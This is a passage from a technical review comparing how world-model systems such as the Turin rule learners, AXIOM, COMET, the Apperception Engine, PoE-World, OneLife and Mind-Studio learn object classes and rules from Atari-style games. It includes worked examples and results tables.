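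AXIOM's motion predictor receives an object's type instead of its slot number, so objects of the same type share their dynamics. What the system learns from one brick can inform its predictions for the other 23. With a separate model for each slot, it would have to see each brick get hit before it could predict what a hit does to that brick.

The Turin system classifies objects by how they behave, and Mongardi's version records position, size and speed but not colour. The Arkanoid game in the 2024 experiments had three rows of bricks in three colours. AXIOM would probably divide them into three types, since recolouring objects during a game makes it create new types, and learn separately that each type vanishes when hit. The Turin system would have no basis for separating the rows. But AXIOM can assign a type as soon as an object appears, whereas the Turin system has to wait until the object's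 behaviour distinguishes it.

For individual identity, AXIOM relies on the continuity of its slots, which carry over from one frame to the next. When a slot receives no pixels, a counter records how long it has gone unused, which helps the system to predict when an object will return to the screen. The probability that the slot has pixels in the current frame is

1 − exp(−ξ · e^(−γu)),

where u is the counter and ξ and γ are constants. If ξ is 0.8 and γu increases by one with each missing frame, the probability starts at 55% and falls to 25%, 10% and 4% over the next three frames.

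AXIOM also stops updating its type and motion models from a slot that it infers to be absent, which should make it less likely to learn false motion from a ball that is out of sight. However, it processes the video once, frame by frame, and keeps no alternative histories to return to if it assigns the wrong pixels to a slot when two objects cross.

### When individual identity matters

For many predictions, knowing an object's type is enough. The bricks in Arkanoid are all alike and never move, so the system can tell them apart by position, and swapping the identifiers of two intact bricks would not change any prediction. Cardone and colleagues (2026) say that the game starts with 24 bricks, but their printed description of the brick class lists only 19 object numbers. They don't explain the difference, which could be a printing error. It may be harmless, since the rule for bricks is the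 same either way, but a model that was really missing five bricks would fail to predict bounces off them.

Moving objects are harder to track. Suppose two identical balls approach each other along a line, each moving 2 pixels per frame. Their patches are at 10 and 22, then 12 and 20, then 14 and 18, then they merge at 16. In the next frame, the patches are at 14 and 18 again. The balls may have passed through each other or bounced. Both would produce the same patches from then on, so no later frame can show which happened.

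The system still has to use its scoring to choose between a bounce and passing through. If it has no rule for bounces, passing through is the simpler explanation because both velocities stay constant. If it has already learned that balls reverse on contact, a bounce is the better explanation because passing through would break that rule twice. The choice doesn't change the predicted patches in this game, but it affects learning. If the system wrongly chooses a bounce, it gains two false examples of a reversal on contact, and it could then predict a reversal when a ball meets some other object.

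Individual identity also matters when two objects look the same but have different histories. In the arcade version of Arkanoid, silver bricks take more than one hit to destroy, so a system has to remember which ones the ball has already hit. If objects like these moved and the system swapped their identifiers, it would give each one the other's history. The Turin system does not yet store such hidden conditions, but Mongardi proposes adding them in future work and gives a locked door and an "energized" ball as examples.

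The paddles in Pong raise the same issue in a game that the Turin system has already modelled. Cardone and colleagues report that the system keeps the paddles as separate objects, numbers 5 and 6, but puts them in one class, with a rule that pressing the up arrow moves a paddle up by 2 pixels. As printed, the rule applies to both paddles. That would be correct if one key moved both, but in a normal game the player controls only one, and the model would wrongly predict that the opponent's paddle moves too. To avoid this, the rule would have to specify which paddle it applies to, or the system would have to split the class. AXIOM would also give two paddles of the same colour and shape a single type, but its motion predictions also depend on position, so it could learn that only the paddle on the right responds to the key.

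## Inferring object classes and rules from observed events

A tracked object's history only describes a past game, so the system needs classes and rules to predict new frames. These depend on each other. A rule that bricks vanish when the ball hits them requires a class of bricks, but the main reason to put 24 shapes into one class is that they all follow such a rule. The Turin group has tried two solutions. The 2024 system searched over complete sets of classes and rules for a finished video, and the later system builds up both frame by frame.

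### The evolutionary search of 2024

Calabrese and colleagues' system uses an evolutionary algorithm, which maintains a population of candidate solutions, makes altered copies of them and keeps the best. Each candidate is a set of classes and rules for the whole video, with at least one of each and no upper limit. A rule's cause is an interaction between two objects, and its effect is a change in some object, which need not be one of those two. Bounces, appearances and disappearances are built-in concepts, so the search only has to find when they happen and to which objects.

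Six operators make the altered copies:

| | Classes | Rules |
|---|---|---|
| Mutation | Moves a random object to another class and deletes the old class if it is now empty | Replaces one part of a rule (a class, the cause or the effect) with a random alternative |
| Removal | Deletes a random class, spreads its objects over the others and discards every rule that involved it | Deletes a random rule |
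| Addition | Creates a class and moves one random object into it | Creates a random rule |

The population has 1,000 candidates. To choose a parent, the algorithm draws two candidates at random and takes the better one. It then applies one of the six operators, chosen with equal probability. It makes 1,000 offspring this way and keeps the best 1,000 of the combined 2,000. It stops after 2,000 generations, or earlier if the best score hasn't improved for 100 generations.

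At 60 frames per second, the two Pong videos last 72 and 101 seconds, and the two Arkanoid videos last 39 and 201 seconds.

The algorithm minimises the fitness

F = U + α(C + R),

where U is the number of unexplained events, C the number of classes and R the number of rules. The weight α was 0.001.

### Decoding the scores

The runs with 30 random seeds converged to scores of 227.006 for Pong and 150.014 for Arkanoid. Because α is so small, the whole number in each score is the number of unexplained events, and the decimals show the total number of classes and rules. The Pong solution leaves 227 events unexplained and has 6 classes and rules, while the Arkanoid solution leaves 150 unexplained and has 14.

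Each unexplained event adds 1 to the score and each rule adds 0.001, so one unexplained event counts as much as 1,000 rules. If the search adds a rule to the Pong solution and that rule explains a single coincidence, the score falls from 227.006 to 226.007, and the new candidate replaces the old one. With fewer than 1,000 classes and rules, simplicity therefore only breaks ties between candidates that leave the same number of events unexplained. If α, the amount each rule adds, were 5, a rule would have to explain at least six events to lower the score.

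The formula also has no term for a predicted event that fails to happen. This may help explain why the search kept a false rule for the ball's disappearance at the net in Pong, since the rule accounted for real gaps in the patches with almost no penalty.

Calabrese and colleagues don't report the total number of events, so we can't tell from the scores how much of each game the rules explain. If the Pong video contained 300 events, the rules would explain 24% of them, and if it contained 2,270, they would explain 90%. There were also two videos of each game, but Calabrese and colleagues report only one score per game and don't say which video it comes from.

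In both games, the search improved on the random candidates of the first generation. With seed 123456, the best first-generation Pong candidate scored 237.006, and the evolved candidate explained ten more events with the same number of classes and rules. In Arkanoid, the score fell from 171.020 to 150.014, which means the evolved candidate explained 21 more events with six fewer classes and rules.

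Some events can't be explained from the video. A player moves the paddle by pressing keys, which the video doesn't show, so a paddle that is about to move looks exactly like one that will stay still. Calabrese and colleagues acknowledge this for Arkanoid, and it also applies to the player-controlled paddles in Pong. Paddle movements could account for many of the 227 unexplained events, but there is no breakdown of those events. The video can also leave an object's class undecided. In Arkanoid, the ball never touched the bottom wall, so the algorithm put that wall in a random class.

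### Building rules frame by frame

Mongardi dropped the evolutionary search because it fitted classes and rules to one fixed sequence of patches. The results were plausible for that sequence but didn't adapt to new sequences, and he wanted a model that could accumulate knowledge across games.

His system revises its rules as each frame arrives. A rule has a cause, a delay in frames, an effect and the numbers the effect needs. When an event and a change consistently occur together, the system writes a rule connecting them and then updates the classes.

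The 1,501-frame game of Arkanoid shows how the rules develop:

| Frame | What happens | Change to the model |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | First frame | All 30 objects are in one class without rules |
| 3 | The ball is moving steadily | The ball gets its own class, with rules for its starting velocity |
| 9 | The paddle has moved left | The paddle gets a class and a rule for the left arrow key |
| 15 | The ball has bounced off the paddle | Contact below the ball reverses its vertical velocity |
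| 34 | The ball has hit a brick from below | Any contact reverses the ball's vertical velocity (wrong); this brick disappears after contact from below |
| 70 | The ball has hit the right wall | Separate rules for contact below, above and on the right replace the wrong rule |
| 80 | A second brick has disappeared | All bricks join one class, including those the ball has not hit |
| 182 | The ball has hit the left wall | The ball gets a rule for contact on the left |
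| 348 | The ball has hit a brick from the left | Bricks disappear after contact from any side |

The system inferred the wrong rule at frame 34 from two bounces, one off the paddle and one off a brick. Both reversed the ball's vertical velocity, so the system generalised to all contacts. A later bounce off the side wall was a counterexample. If the game had ended before frame 70, the error would have stayed in the model.

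Ghisolfo reports that the inferred rules matched the simulator in deterministic games. However, one of the two rules she prints as examples is this same over-general one, in which any contact reverses the vertical velocity. It would send the ball the wrong way off a side wall, an error that a reader can find without running the system.

The method detects correlations, as both Mongardi and Ghisolfo acknowledge. It can't distinguish an event that causes a change from one that merely accompanies it. Cardone and colleagues nevertheless call the resulting rules "causal laws", a stronger claim than the method supports.

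### Linear updates

For numerical properties, the effect in a rule has the form

new value = a × old value + b.

With a = 1 and b = −2, the value falls by 2, which is how a paddle moves up. With a = −1 and b = 0, it changes sign, as in a bounce. With a = 0 and b = 1, it becomes 1 whatever it was before, which is how the ball starts moving.

The observations often don't determine a and b. In Mongardi's basic game, the ball moves one pixel per frame along each axis, so contact below always changes its vertical velocity from 1 to −1. Many pairs of numbers fit this, and they only give different predictions at a different speed:

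| Update | Old velocity 1 | Old velocity 2 |
|---|---|---|
| −1 × v + 0 | −1 | −2 |
| 0 × v − 1 | −1 | −1 |
| 1 × v − 2 | −1 | 0 |

Only the first is a proper bounce at both speeds. Mongardi doesn't explain how the system chooses it, so the sensible preference for reversing a sign was probably built in. When he doubled the ball's horizontal speed, the system relearned the same bounce rules, and only the starting velocity changed, from 1 to 2. It also found the same rules with a ball five times as large, although that ball usually destroyed several bricks at once.

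### The learned classes

Cardone and colleagues list the classes the system found in its remake of Pong and the one it added for the bricks in Arkanoid. The system identifies its classes only by number, so the names here are for the reader.

| Class | Position | Same shape within the class | Rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walls (4 objects) | Constant | No | None |
| Ball (1 object) | Variable | Yes | Game start: vx = 0 · vx + 1 and vy = 0 · vy + 1. Contact top or bottom: vy = −1 · vy + 0. Contact left or right: vx = −1 · vx + 0 |
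| Paddles (2 objects) | Horizontal constant, vertical variable | Yes | Up arrow: y = 1 · y − 2. Down arrow: y = 1 · y + 2 |
| Bricks (Arkanoid) | Constant | Yes | Contact(ball, brick) → Disappearance(brick) |

A reader can run the ball's rules by hand. Suppose the ball starts at (60, 48), touches the floor when its vertical position is 50, and touches the right wall when its horizontal position is 63. An event in one frame sets the ball's velocity in the next frame, and the ball then moves by that velocity.

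| Frame | Velocity | Position | Event | Effect on the next frame |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (0, 0) | (60, 48) | Game start | Both velocities become 1 |
| 1 | (1, 1) | (61, 49) | None | None |
| 2 | (1, 1) | (62, 50) | Contact bottom | Vertical velocity changes sign |
| 3 | (1, −1) | (63, 49) | Contact right | Horizontal velocity changes sign |
| 4 | (−1, −1) | (62, 48) | None | None |
| 5 | (−1, −1) | (61, 47) | None | None |

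Most of these movements come from the programmers' built-in assumption that objects keep moving at the same velocity, so no printed rule adds velocity to position. The programmers also wrote the test for contact. The learned rules describe only exceptions to steady motion.

Cardone and colleagues say that the ball starts in a random direction, but the start rule always sends it down and to the right. A linear update gives one result for each old value, so it cannot represent a random choice.

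To learn rules for the paddle, the system needs key presses, which come from the game's log rather than the video. When Mongardi left them out, the system found the same paddle class but no rules for it. This extra information lets the later system explain paddle movements that the 2024 system could not, so the improvement is not evidence of a better learning method.

### Reusing classes in another game

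The system can reuse an existing class in a new game. It assigns an object to the class when the object's behaviour matches, and the object inherits all the class's rules, including those for events that haven't yet happened in the new game.

Mongardi measured how much time this saves. He first trained the system on a game with only a ball and four walls, then gave it the full Arkanoid game. It recognised the ball at frame 3, and the ball's rules remained stable from then on. Learning those rules from scratch had taken 182 frames. When the system started with classes from a full Arkanoid game, its whole model was stable at frame 34, compared with frame 348 before. These results come from individual games, so they show that reuse works but not how much time it saves on average.

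Shape affects how quickly the system recognises bricks. When the bricks came in two sizes, it assigned the first group to the brick class after one of them disappeared at frame 40, and the second after a similar event at frame 110. When every brick was a different size, it recognised each one only when the ball destroyed it.

In a preliminary experiment on reuse between games, Cardone and colleagues gave the system the classes it had learned from Pong and then showed it Arkanoid. It reused the classes for the walls and the ball and created new ones for the bricks and the paddle. They report no frame counts or error rates, and the transfer was fairly easy because the ball follows nearly the same rules in both remakes. A person would probably see the Arkanoid paddle as the Pong paddle turned on its side, but the system represents vertical and horizontal movement as unrelated properties, so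 it had to learn the paddle as a new class.

Inheriting untested rules is risky. In one of Mongardi's tests, the ball had a new starting speed, so the system first gave it a new class. After a single bounce off the paddle, the system copied the old rules for all four sides into that class. The copied rules were correct because the walls hadn't changed. In a game with a sticky left wall, the copied rule for that wall would be wrong until the ball reached it.

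### COMET and equations over console memory

COMET (Dillies, Delfosse and colleagues, *Better Decisions through the Right Causal World Model*, 2025) learns the original Atari games and allows much more general equations. It uses symbolic regression, which searches for a formula that fits the data and favours short formulas. The data include the console's memory as well as the objects on the screen.

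COMET first looks for the memory value behind each visible property. In Pong, it found that the ball's vertical position is ram[54] − 14, where ram[54] is one of the console's 128 bytes. It then looks for an equation that describes how this byte changes. In this case, it found that the new ram[54] is the old ram[54] + ram[56]. If the two bytes hold 100 and 2, the ball is at 86 now and at 88 in the next step. Since ram[56] appears in the equation, COMET adds it to the list of values to explain. It continues until the list is empty, and a language model then suggests a name for each value, such as "vertical velocity".

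The data for each game came from one human-played episode of about 8,000 steps. The researchers then checked some equations by changing values in memory directly. For example, the ball should move only vertically after they set its horizontal speed to zero. These checks give better evidence of causation than correlations in recorded play, but COMET doesn't yet run them itself.

COMET's Pong model contains an error that illustrates the difference. The game's code makes the opponent's paddle follow the ball, so the paddle's speed nearly always equals the ball's vertical speed. COMET's learned rule moves the paddle by ram[56], the ball's speed. The true rule compares the positions of the paddle and ball, but this takes a longer formula, and the search selected the shorter one. The two rules give different results when, for example, the paddle is at vertical position 100 and the ball is below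 it at 120, moving up by 2. COMET's rule moves the paddle up to 98, but the game moves it down.

COMET made the opposite mistake in Freeway, where a chicken crosses a road. It used ram[22] in its equations for the cars' movement because that byte held −1 throughout play. Changing the byte had no effect on the cars' speed, so the constant −1 would have been simpler and correct. The model did correctly include counters that make some cars move only every third or fourth frame. The Turin rules have no equivalent because they can't refer to a hidden counter.

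The printed Pong model also has no equation for how the ball's two speeds change, so it moves the ball in a straight line and never makes it bounce. The Turin system instead has straight motion built in and learns the bounces.

Dillies and colleagues acknowledge that access to memory makes their setting less realistic than learning from the screen. They argue that exact models are still useful as a target for other methods and for rewriting games to run faster.

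### The Apperception Engine and unified theories

*Making sense of sensory input* (Evans, Hernández-Orallo and colleagues, 2019) introduced the Apperception Engine, which searches for a logical theory of its entire input. A theory has objects and properties, initial facts, rules, and constraints such as "every sensor is either on or off". Some rules derive further facts about the same moment, and causal rules determine facts about the next one. A fact stays true until something incompatible replaces it.

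The theory must reproduce every observation and satisfy four "unity conditions":

- **Spatial unity:** a chain of relations connects every pair of objects.
- **Conceptual unity:** every property or relation appears in a constraint.
- **Static unity:** the facts at each moment satisfy all the constraints and static rules.
- **Temporal unity:** causal rules connect each moment to the next.

Evans and colleagues switched off each condition in turn and found that predictions became noticeably worse, so the conditions do contribute to the results.

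Among the theories that qualify, the engine selects the one with the smallest total of starting facts and rule terms, so simplicity is again the criterion. In this basic form, the engine rejects any theory that leaves an observation unexplained, whereas the 2024 Turin search could accept an explanation that left 227 events unexplained.

An example from *Apperception*, a later account of the engine, shows how it can add things that nobody observed. Two sensors, a and b, switch on and off in a repeating pattern: both on, then only b, then only a. One theory explains this with three hidden properties and has a size of 16. A smaller theory adds a hidden third object, c, and arranges the three in a ring. Each object passes its state to its neighbour, so a single "off" travels from c to a to b and back to c. This theory has six starting facts and two rules with three terms each, for a size of 12.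 The Turin system never adds an object this way, because all its objects start as patches.

The original engine and the version in *Evaluating the Apperception Engine* (2020) both needed input that another system had already divided into discrete facts. *Apperception* adds a small neural network with binary weights and finds the weights and the rules together. The test game was Sokoban, in which a player pushes blocks around a grid. From a single sequence of 17 noisy images, each 20 by 20 pixels and paired with an action, the engine learned rules for moving and pushing that apply to a grid of any size. A neural network was less accurate, even when trained on up to 10,000 examples. *Apperception* argues that a model for long-term planning has to be exact, because at 99% accuracy per step, the chance of predicting 100 steps in a row correctly is only about 37%.

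The researchers supplied a lot of the structure. They told the engine the size of each grid square and which squares were neighbours, and they chose the training sequence carefully. *Apperception* calls the learned rules "provably correct", but this presumably refers to a simplified version of the game, because in ordinary Sokoban a block against a wall stops the player, and the printed movement rules don't include this condition.

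The search also takes a great deal of computation. Processing those 17 images took 48 hours and 5 gigabytes of memory, and *Apperception* leaves Atari games to future work. Mongardi's system processed a game of 1,501 frames, but it started with clean patches and a much narrower range of possible rules.

### A bounce that depends on the point of contact

To predict the angled bounces of arcade Pong, a rule needs the distance between the ball's centre and the paddle's centre. The four rule languages differ in whether they can use it:

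| System | Form of a rule | Bounce angle from the point of contact | Other limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turin, 2024 | Interaction → named effect | The ball "bounces", with no learned formula for the angle | Cannot use key presses |
| Turin, 2026 | Event → a × old value + b | No | No random outcomes, hidden counters or values taken from another object |
| COMET | Equation over memory values, with a condition | Yes, in principle | Needs the console's memory |
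| Apperception Engine | Logical rule over discrete facts | Only with separate cases for different contact points | No continuous change, exceptions or random outcomes |

Calabrese and colleagues tested Pong with simple bounces and with angled ones, and report "slightly different results" without giving separate scores. In the current Turin language, the new velocity can depend only on the old one. The programmers could work around this by adding events such as "contact with the left end of the paddle", each with its own a and b. The Apperception Engine could use a similar list of cases. COMET could express an angled bounce in a single formula that uses the positions of both objects, but its printed Pong model has no bounces, so it is unclear whether its search would find that formula.

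The same restriction affects other common movements. An opponent that follows the ball needs a rule that uses the ball's position. Gravity fits the linear form, since it adds a constant to the vertical velocity, but it acts in every frame, and the Turin rules apply only when an event triggers them. Cardone and colleagues list continuous forces, partly hidden states and randomness among the things their rules may not handle.

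In one test, Mongardi made the ball's speed change almost randomly after each contact. The system kept the rules for the start of the game and correctly wrote none for bounces, since they followed no fixed rule. This suggests it might also write no rule for angled bounces, which could look equally irregular to a system that doesn't measure the point of contact. A reader would see that a bounce rule was missing, but could not tell from the model whether the game was random or the rule language lacked a variable.

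## Rules stored as motion models or as program code

A rule in the current Turin system computes the new value of an object's property from its old value alone, so it cannot use a second object's position. AXIOM instead keeps a library of motions and a separate model that chooses among them. PoE-World, OneLife and Mind-Studio store Python programs written by a language model. Both approaches can represent behaviour that the Turin rules cannot, but the programs also draw on the language model's knowledge of games, which makes it harder to tell what a system learned from the play it observed.

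### AXIOM's library of linear motions

AXIOM's transition mixture model is a numbered list of linear motions. An object that follows motion l has a next state close to

next state = Dₗx + bₗ,

where x is a list of numbers that describe the object now, such as its position. Dₗ is a matrix of multipliers and bₗ is a list of amounts to add. The full formula in *AXIOM* is, in slightly simplified notation,

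p(xₜ | xₜ₋₁, sₜ) = ∏ₗ N(xₜ; Dₗxₜ₋₁ + bₗ, 2I)^(sₜₗ).

The switch sₜₗ is 1 for the motion the object follows and 0 for the others, so only one Gaussian remains, as in the slot model. The term 2I gives every number in the state a fixed variance of 2.

Take a ball with horizontal position p and horizontal velocity v. Two motions cover most of what it does in Pong:

| Motion | New position | New velocity | D (rows) | b |
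|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free flight | p + v | v | (1, 1), (0, 1) | (0, 0) |
| Bounce off a vertical surface | p − v | −v | (1, −1), (0, −1) | (0, 0) |

A paddle that moves up by 2 pixels needs a third motion, which leaves the old position as it is and adds −2.

The Turin update, a × old value + b, is the special case in which each property's new value depends only on its own old value. Because D can combine properties, AXIOM can learn that velocity adds to position, which the Turin programmers had to build in. All slots share the library, so AXIOM can apply a motion learned from one object to any other.

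### Choosing a motion

The recurrent mixture model determines which motion applies. It groups the situations that objects have been in into clusters, called components. For each object it uses two sets of information:

- **Continuous features (f):** some of the object's own numbers, such as its position, and the horizontal and vertical displacement to the nearest object.
- **Discrete features (d):** the object's type, the nearest object's type, the action, the motion that followed and the reward.

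The probability of these features under component m is

p(f, d | m) = N(f; μₘ, Σₘ) · ∏ᵢ Cat(dᵢ; αₘᵢ),

where Cat is a table of probabilities for one discrete feature.

While AXIOM learns, all the features are available, including the motion and the reward. When it predicts, those two are missing, so it finds the components that match the other features and outputs the motion and reward that usually go with them.

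Suppose the right paddle is at horizontal position 78 and the ball approaches it at 2 pixels per frame. To keep the arithmetic short, let two equally common components differ only in the distance to the paddle and the motion that follows. The "open space" component has a mean distance of 20 with a standard deviation of 8, and free flight always follows. The "at the paddle" component has a mean of 2 with a standard deviation of 0.5, and a bounce always follows. The probability of a bounce is then

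N(distance; 2, 0.5²) / (N(distance; 2, 0.5²) + N(distance; 20, 8²)).

At a distance of 4, the two densities are 0.0003 and 0.0067, so a bounce has a probability of about 4%. At a distance of 2, they are 0.80 and 0.004, so a bounce is nearly certain.

| Frame | Ball's position | Distance to the paddle | Probability of a bounce | Most likely next position and velocity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 72 | 6 | 0% | 74, 2 |
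| 2 | 74 | 4 | 4% | 76, 2 |
| 3 | 76 | 2 | Over 99% | 74, −2 |
| 4 | 74 | 4 | 4% | 72, −2 |

The discrete features matter in other situations. The type of the nearest object distinguishes a solid paddle from an object the ball can pass through, such as a coin. The action determines the paddle's motion but has no effect on the ball. Another component could cover a ball that has got past the paddle, with a reward of −1.

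This design can approximate the angled bounces of arcade Pong. AXIOM's formula for the ball's motion doesn't include the paddle's position, so AXIOM cannot compute the new angle directly from that position. Instead, it can learn several bounce motions and select one based on the vertical displacement between ball and paddle, such as a steep upward bounce near the paddle's top edge. With enough motions, the bounce angles come close to those given by a continuous formula.

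AXIOM's emphasis on the nearest object is a limitation because an opponent's paddle that follows a distant ball may be closer to a wall, and the displacement to the wall doesn't help predict where the paddle will go. The researchers tried a version in which they set by hand the distance at which objects count as interacting. Average scores rose in nine of their ten games, some only slightly, but they had to tune the distance for each game. AXIOM therefore seems to use a good part of its experience learning when objects interact.

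### Adding and merging components

Both models start small and grow as the slot model does, adding a component when no existing one explains a new observation y well enough. The threshold is

τ = log p₀(y) + log α.

Here p₀(y) is the density under an empty component, and α controls how readily the model grows.

The first bounce shows why the transition model needs to be able to add motions. At frame 3, free flight predicts position 78 and velocity 2, but the ball appears at 74 with velocity −2. If the prediction misses the threshold, the model adds a motion. One bounce does not determine that motion, because it gives only two equations for the six numbers that D and b contain in this example. Bounces at other positions and speeds narrow these numbers down. The Turin system has the same problem determining a and b.

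The recurrent model also records the situation in which each bounce happened, including where. If the first bounce was at height 40 and the second at height 90, AXIOM may have two narrow components, and a ball that reaches the paddle at height 65 fits neither well.

AXIOM uses Bayesian model reduction to merge components of its recurrent model. Every 500 frames, it samples up to 2,000 components in use and generates artificial data from its own model to find similar ones. It then tries merges one at a time, keeping each only if it lowers the expected free energy of the model's predictions of the reward and the next motion. Free energy is, roughly, a measure that penalises both poor fit and unnecessary complexity.

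In the example, merging the two bounces gives a component with a mean height of 65 and a standard deviation of 25, so the ball at height 65 is now at its centre. If the second component had recorded a missed ball and a lost point, the merged component would predict a mixture of bouncing and missing, and the test should reject the merge. In the researchers' own example, AXIOM merges separate records of a ball hitting the bottom of the screen into a general prediction of a penalty there.

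Merging helped most in games where the same interaction happens in many places. Without it, the total reward over 10,000 steps fell from 190 to 45 in Gold and from 206 to 48 in Hunt, averaged over ten runs. In Cross, the agent did better without merging, scoring −34 instead of −68, although the runs varied a lot. *AXIOM* suggests that early merging reduced the incentive to explore in that game.

A merge is also a guess about places the agent hasn't visited. If the paddle had a gap at height 65, the merged component would wrongly predict a bounce there until a ball went through. The Turin system risked the same kind of error when it generalised from two bounces to all contacts.

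### PoE-World's product of small programs

*PoE-World* (Piriyakulkij, Liang and colleagues, 2025) combines hundreds of short Python programs into one world model. The name stands for "product of programmatic experts", where each expert is a program that covers one aspect of the game. A language model writes the programs from descriptions of short stretches of play.

PoE-World skips segmentation. Its input is a list of objects from OCAtari, each with a category, a bounding box and a velocity. OCAtari did not detect objects reliably enough, so the researchers corrected it by hand for each game and tested PoE-World on only two, Pong and Montezuma's Revenge. In Montezuma's Revenge, the player climbs ladders and avoids a skull to reach a key.

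Learning begins with a demonstration of fewer than 1,000 frames. A typical program might specify that if the action is "left" and the player is on a platform, the player's horizontal velocity becomes −2. The program returns a single value, but PoE-World converts it into a distribution that puts most of the probability on this value and a little on the alternatives. If the condition doesn't hold, or if the program doesn't mention an attribute, every value is equally likely. The combined prediction is

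p(oₜ₊₁ | o₁:ₜ, a₁:ₜ) ∝ ∏ᵢ pᵢ(oₜ₊₁ | o₁:ₜ, a₁:ₜ)^θᵢ.

Here o₁:ₜ and a₁:ₜ are the observations and actions so far, pᵢ is the prediction of program i, and θᵢ is its weight. The sign ∝ means PoE-World rescales the products so that the probabilities add up to 1, separately for each attribute of each object.

Two programs are enough to show how this works for a ball:

- Program 1: the ball keeps its horizontal velocity.
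- Program 2: if the ball touches a paddle, its horizontal velocity changes sign.

Suppose the ball has velocity 2 and touches a paddle, and the possible new velocities are −2, 0 and 2. Each program gives its own answer 80% and the other two 10% each. With a weight of 1 for program 1 and θ for program 2, the probability of a reversal is

8^θ / (8^θ + 9).

| Weight of program 2 | Ball reverses | Ball stops | Ball continues |
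|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 10% | 80% |
| 1 | 47% | 6% | 47% |
| 2 | 88% | 1% | 11% |
| 3 | 98% | 0% | 2% |

When the ball is in open space, program 2 gives every velocity the same probability. This factor cancels in the rescaling, so program 1 alone determines the prediction, whatever the weight of program 2.

PoE-World finds the weights by maximising the total log probability of the observed play,

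Σₜ log p(oₜ₊₁ | o₁:ₜ, a₁:ₜ).

A larger weight θ makes the contact frames more probable if the ball reversed every time it touched the paddle in the demonstration, and a smaller θ does so if the ball always passed through. PoE-World then deletes programs with weights below a threshold, and repeats the cycle of writing, fitting and deleting programs as the agent plays.

Every wrong prediction lowers the probability the model assigns to what actually happened, so this method penalizes false rules, which the 2024 Turin search did not.

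The predictions can still be too vague for planning. A program for falling may assign some probability to the player sinking into the floor. PoE-World therefore also learns hard constraints, yes-or-no tests that rule out impossible scenes. In Montezuma's Revenge, removing them reduced successful plans from five to two out of nine, while the share of correctly predicted frames hardly changed (31% with constraints, 30% without). Nine attempts are few, but the result suggests that prediction accuracy can fail to reflect errors that matter a great deal to a player.

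That 31% comes from 1,000 frames of random play in Montezuma's Revenge. WorldCoder, an earlier system in which a language model writes one program for the whole game, predicted 10% correctly. PoE-World correctly predicted 76% of the individual attributes of moving objects, compared with 58% for WorldCoder.

### OneLife's laws from a single episode

In *One Life to Learn*, Khan, Prasad and colleagues (2025) use a similar product in a game with many more kinds of behaviour. Crafter is a two-dimensional survival game in which the player gathers wood and stone, makes tools and fights zombies. The researchers rebuilt it as Crafter-OO, which provides the whole state as structured text, including the player's inventory and the time before a zombie can attack again.

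Their system, OneLife, learns from one episode without rewards or set goals. A language model controls the player and has the general task of finding out how the world works. It survived for about 400 steps on average, compared with 100 for a player that acted at random. The system then compares each state with the next and identifies what changed. For each change, it asks a language model for laws, which have a precondition and an effect:

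- **Precondition:** the action is "do", the player faces stone, and the inventory contains a pickaxe.
- **Effect:** the amount of stone in the inventory rises by one.

A law can also have a random effect. One of the printed laws lets a skeleton move by up to one square in any direction, while another keeps it where it is. OneLife combines such laws by the formula

p(o = v | s, a) ∝ ∏ φᵢ(o = v | s, a)^θᵢ,

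where v is a possible value of attribute o, and φᵢ is the prediction of law i. The product includes only laws whose preconditions hold and which make a prediction about o. When OneLife fits the weights, each transition changes only the weights of the laws that applied to it.

Khan and colleagues contrast this with PoE-World, where they believe the uniform predictions from irrelevant programs make the result noisier. In the formula, an exactly uniform prediction cancels out, as in the ball example, so the difference in results may come from how the two fitting procedures work in practice.

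The researchers tested prediction in two ways. For ranking, the model received 7 to 11 candidate next states, only one of them true, and had to give the true one the highest probability. In a false state, for example, the player might have moved without a movement action or received the wrong tool. The mean reciprocal rank gives partial credit, with 1 for ranking the true state first, 1/2 for second and 1/3 for third. For fidelity, the model generated a next state, and the researchers counted the edits needed to turn it into the true one.

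| Model | True state ranked first | Mean reciprocal rank | Edits needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 8.5% | 0.322 | 121.5 |
| WorldCoder | 0.0% | 0.264 | 27.2 |
| OneLife's laws with PoE-World's fitting | 10.8% | 0.351 | 10.6 |
| OneLife's laws without fitted weights | 13.0% | 0.429 | 8.5 |
| OneLife | 18.7% | 0.479 | 8.8 |

Khan and colleagues averaged these results over ten trials. OneLife ranks states best, but its 18.7% is modest, because a random guess among 7 to 11 candidates would be right 9% to 14% of the time. For the third row, the researchers gave PoE-World OneLife's exploration and laws, so the row compares only the two ways of fitting weights and doesn't test the original PoE-World.

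The edit counts are harder to interpret. A state has about 150 elements, and OneLife gets roughly nine of them wrong. Since most of a state stays the same from one step to the next, a model that always predicted "no change" might also need few edits, but the comparison doesn't include such a model. Fitting the weights increased the number of edits from 8.5 to 8.8.

A third test used the model to compare two plans in each of three situations. In one, the player could fight two zombies immediately or make a sword first. OneLife chose the better plan all three times, which would happen by chance one time in eight. In the zombie situation, it predicted the reward closely for making the sword (2.03, against a true value of 2.0) but overestimated it for fighting immediately (1.67, against 1.0).

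### Mind-Studio's standalone programs

*Mind-Studio* (Dong, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) returns to a single program for each game. A language model writes a small simulator that updates and draws the objects, so the simulator can run without the Atari emulator. The input again comes from OCAtari. The games are Montezuma's Revenge, Alien, Assault and Skiing.

The whole program has to be based on the transitions that fit into one prompt, so Mind-Studio scores transitions and selects the most informative ones. An object that moves by dx and dy adds 1 + 0.3|dx| + 0.5|dy| to a transition's score. Each appearance or disappearance of an object adds 10, as does each explicit game event, and each change in a relation between objects adds 4. Walking 2 pixels to the right scores 1.6, while picking up a key scores at least 10 because the key disappears from the scene.

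Mind-Studio also stores only what changed in each transition. In the Montezuma's Revenge experiments, this made room for 279 transitions instead of 17 complete ones. The prompt also includes a "skill file" that describes the game's objects, actions, fixed layout and purpose. For Montezuma's Revenge, it includes the facts that touching a skull is fatal and that the player needs the key. The language model can therefore read some of the rules instead of inferring them from play.

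To test a program, Dong and colleagues start it and the emulator from the same state and hold one action for 8 frames, or 16 in Skiing. A prediction is correct only if the program puts the player at exactly the same pixel as the emulator does. They don't check the positions of enemies and other objects.

| Game | Mind-Studio on random play | PoE-World on random play | Language model predicting directly | Mind-Studio during planning |
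|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alien | 16% | 23% | 16% | 50% |
| Assault | 98% | 33% | 0% | 95% |
| Skiing | 69% | 66% | 31% | 9% |
| Montezuma's Revenge | 16% | 5% | 12% | 49% |

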